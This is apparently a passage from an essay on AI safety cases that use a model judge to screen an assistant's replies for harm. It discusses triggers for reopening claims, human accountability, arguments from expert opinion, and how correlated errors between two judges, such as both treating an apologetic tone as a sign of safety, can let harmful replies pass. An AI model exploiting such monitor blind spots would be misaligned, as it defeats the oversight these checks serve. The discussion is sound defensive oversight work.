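Repeating the verdicts requires the same judge, which the provider may withdraw. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that companies building on a provider's model may have no control over its updates. They propose a registry of verified safety cases, which overseers could use to trace changes from one version to the next. The registry would keep the documents but not the model, so a company that wants its verdicts to stay repeatable could use an open-weight judge, if an accurate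 enough one exists, and keep a copy. Without a copy, a reader can still challenge the verdicts by reading the stored replies. Some of these will contain private conversations, so the regulator may have to read them on the company's premises.

### What should reopen the argument

When the company adopts a new version of the judge, any claim that uses the old version's error rates is open again until the company has run the new version on the labelled replies. The change doesn't affect the 2% claim about the trial, because that claim depends on the readings.

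If the rubric changes, both kinds of claim need rechecking. The readers applied the old definition of harm, so they have to reread any reply that the new wording might cover.

A change in the population of replies also reopens both. The company might release the assistant in French, open it to teenagers or update it to write longer answers. In each case, nobody has sampled the new replies, and the judge's old error rates may not apply to them.

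The judge may change without the company knowing, so the company can check by running it every week on the same 200 labelled replies. If two verdicts usually differ from the previous week's and one week fifteen do, something has probably changed at the provider's end. The company should also reopen the argument after a serious incident. One harmful reply doesn't refute a claim of "fewer than 2%", but it may reveal a kind of harm that nobody had tested the judge or the readers on.

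The company should set these triggers before release. Otherwise, people with a launch date to meet will decide whether fifteen changed verdicts are too many.

### Who answers for the verdict

The safety case should name one person who is accountable for the model's verdicts, such as the company's head of evaluation. This provides the human speaker Sparrow asks for and, like the redraft of Rule 707, has a human expert back the machine's output.

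She has to know how the company sampled the replies, what the rubric leaves out, which replies the error rates are based on, and which sub-goals failed, but she doesn't have to explain the model's inner workings. If a regulator asks why the judge passed reply 4,217, she should say she doesn't know. She can then show the regulator the reply and, if somebody has read it, that person's label. She should also know whom to ask about a drug dose, since she is unlikely to be a pharmacist. She needs the authority to withdraw the claim, because otherwise her name adds little to the document.

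### Whether expert opinion is too weak to use

All this assumes that an expert's opinion is useful evidence. Mizrahi objects that it usually isn't, an objection Walton tried to answer with the critical questions. *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?* (Mizrahi, 2019) restates the objection as a test: an appeal to an expert is weak unless her saying something makes it significantly more likely to be true. Mizrahi thinks studies of expert performance show that it doesn't.

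Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, replied that the test ignores how confidently the expert speaks. In his view, an expert's tentative opinion can still be a good reason for tentative belief. Mizrahi answers that this confuses how strongly someone believes a claim with how well the evidence supports it. He seems right for safety cases, since a regulator wants to know how well the evidence supports the claim.

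Botting also argues that once somebody shows that an expert is usually right, the appeal to her opinion becomes an ordinary inductive argument from her track record. Mizrahi agrees that such an argument would be strong if its premise were true, but says the premise is probably false for human experts. The company can test the premise for a model judge by measuring how often the model is right.

The measurements partly support each side. Before the judge evaluates a reply, the chance that it is harmful is 0.88%. A verdict of "harmful" raises this to about 58%, so it easily passes Mizrahi's test. A verdict of "harmless" raises the chance that the reply is harmless from 99.1% to 99.8%, which is hardly a significant increase. The original claim relied on 9,880 "harmless" verdicts.

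A coin toss is the wrong baseline for judging whether replies are harmful, because a novice who called every reply harmless would nearly always be right. Mizrahi also argues that experts who do no better than novices do no better than chance, but this assumes that novices guess and are right half the time.

### Whether the scheme hides its premises

In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes* (2016), the philosopher Christoph Lumer objects to the scheme itself. He asks why honesty isn't a premise from the start if the argument needs an honest source. He also objects that an argument's quality can't depend on whether somebody happens to ask the right question. The company's 1% claim would be no better supported if its regulator didn't ask about bias.

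The GSN fragment reflects both points. Each question becomes a sub-goal that the company must address whether or not anybody asks, and Walton's questions serve only as a checklist for writing the sub-goals.

Lumer would go further and replace the schemes with probabilistic arguments. His version of the argument from position to know adds a premise that honest sources are right about matters within their competence in, say, 95% of cases. It also assumes that the listener has no better information, which is easy to overlook in a safety case. For example, once a doctor has read reply 4,217, the judge's average accuracy is no longer the best evidence about that reply.

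Lumer (2022) concludes in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes* that the schemes are neither effective nor truly justified. That seems too harsh for their use here, though even a more sympathetic account, *The assessment of argumentation from expert opinion* (2011), finds the critical questions useful but fairly unsystematic. Nothing in the list shows that six is the right number of questions. Hahn and Hornikx point out that one could always add another, such as whether somebody had drugged the expert without her knowledge. The company can't list every such possibility in advance, which is another reason to have triggers that reopen the argument.

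### How the answers combine

Hahn and Hornikx's main complaint is that the questions have answers of varying strength, but formal versions of the scheme end in a plain "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The company's table has the same fault. Consistency would fail whether moving the exception raised the flags to 169 or to 1,690. They propose combining the schemes with Bayes' theorem, which carries the strength of each piece of evidence through to the conclusion:

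odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A "harmful" verdict has a ratio of 0.80/0.005, or 160, in favour of harm. A "harmless" verdict has a ratio of 0.995/0.20, or about 5, in favour of harmlessness, and it reduces the chance of harm from 0.88% to 0.18%.

A second judge adds less evidence when its errors are correlated with the first judge's. Suppose the two have the same error rates and both pass a reply. If their errors were independent, the combined ratio would be about 25 and the chance of harm would fall to 0.04%. With a correlation of 0.6, like the one between frontier judges' errors on safety pairs, the ratio would be only about 7 and the chance of harm would be 0.12%.

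Answering the six questions one by one can hide this overlap. Suppose both judges learned from similar training data to treat an apologetic tone as a sign of safety. The second judge agrees with the first, so the company marks the second-judge part of the consistency sub-goal as met. The company is then tempted to cite the same agreement for the trustworthiness sub-goal, which is still open, as evidence that the first judge isn't biased. But the shared bias produced the agreement, and a reader may not see the connection because the two sub-goals sit on separate branches of the diagram.

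A shared cause doesn't always weaken the argument. If two sub-goals each have a 90% chance of holding and are independent, both hold 81% of the time. If they always hold or fail together, both hold 90% of the time. A shared cause is dangerous when the company uses one answer to make up for a gap in another. This can be legitimate, as when the blind readings made the judge's bias irrelevant to the 2% claim, but only if the same fault can't affect both answers.

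Formal methods don't yet settle how much one model's answer should add to another's. Walton concedes that his preferred software has no way to weigh arguments that support each other, such as those of the two geologists who vouched for the Getty kouros. A full Bayesian model could do it, but the company would have to guess the probability that two AI models share an undiscovered blind spot.

The company can at least add a suspected shared cause of error to the argument as a defeater on both sub-goals, such as "Both judges may treat an apology as a sign of safety." It can then run the earlier test with added apologies on both judges and check whether they miss the same harmful replies.
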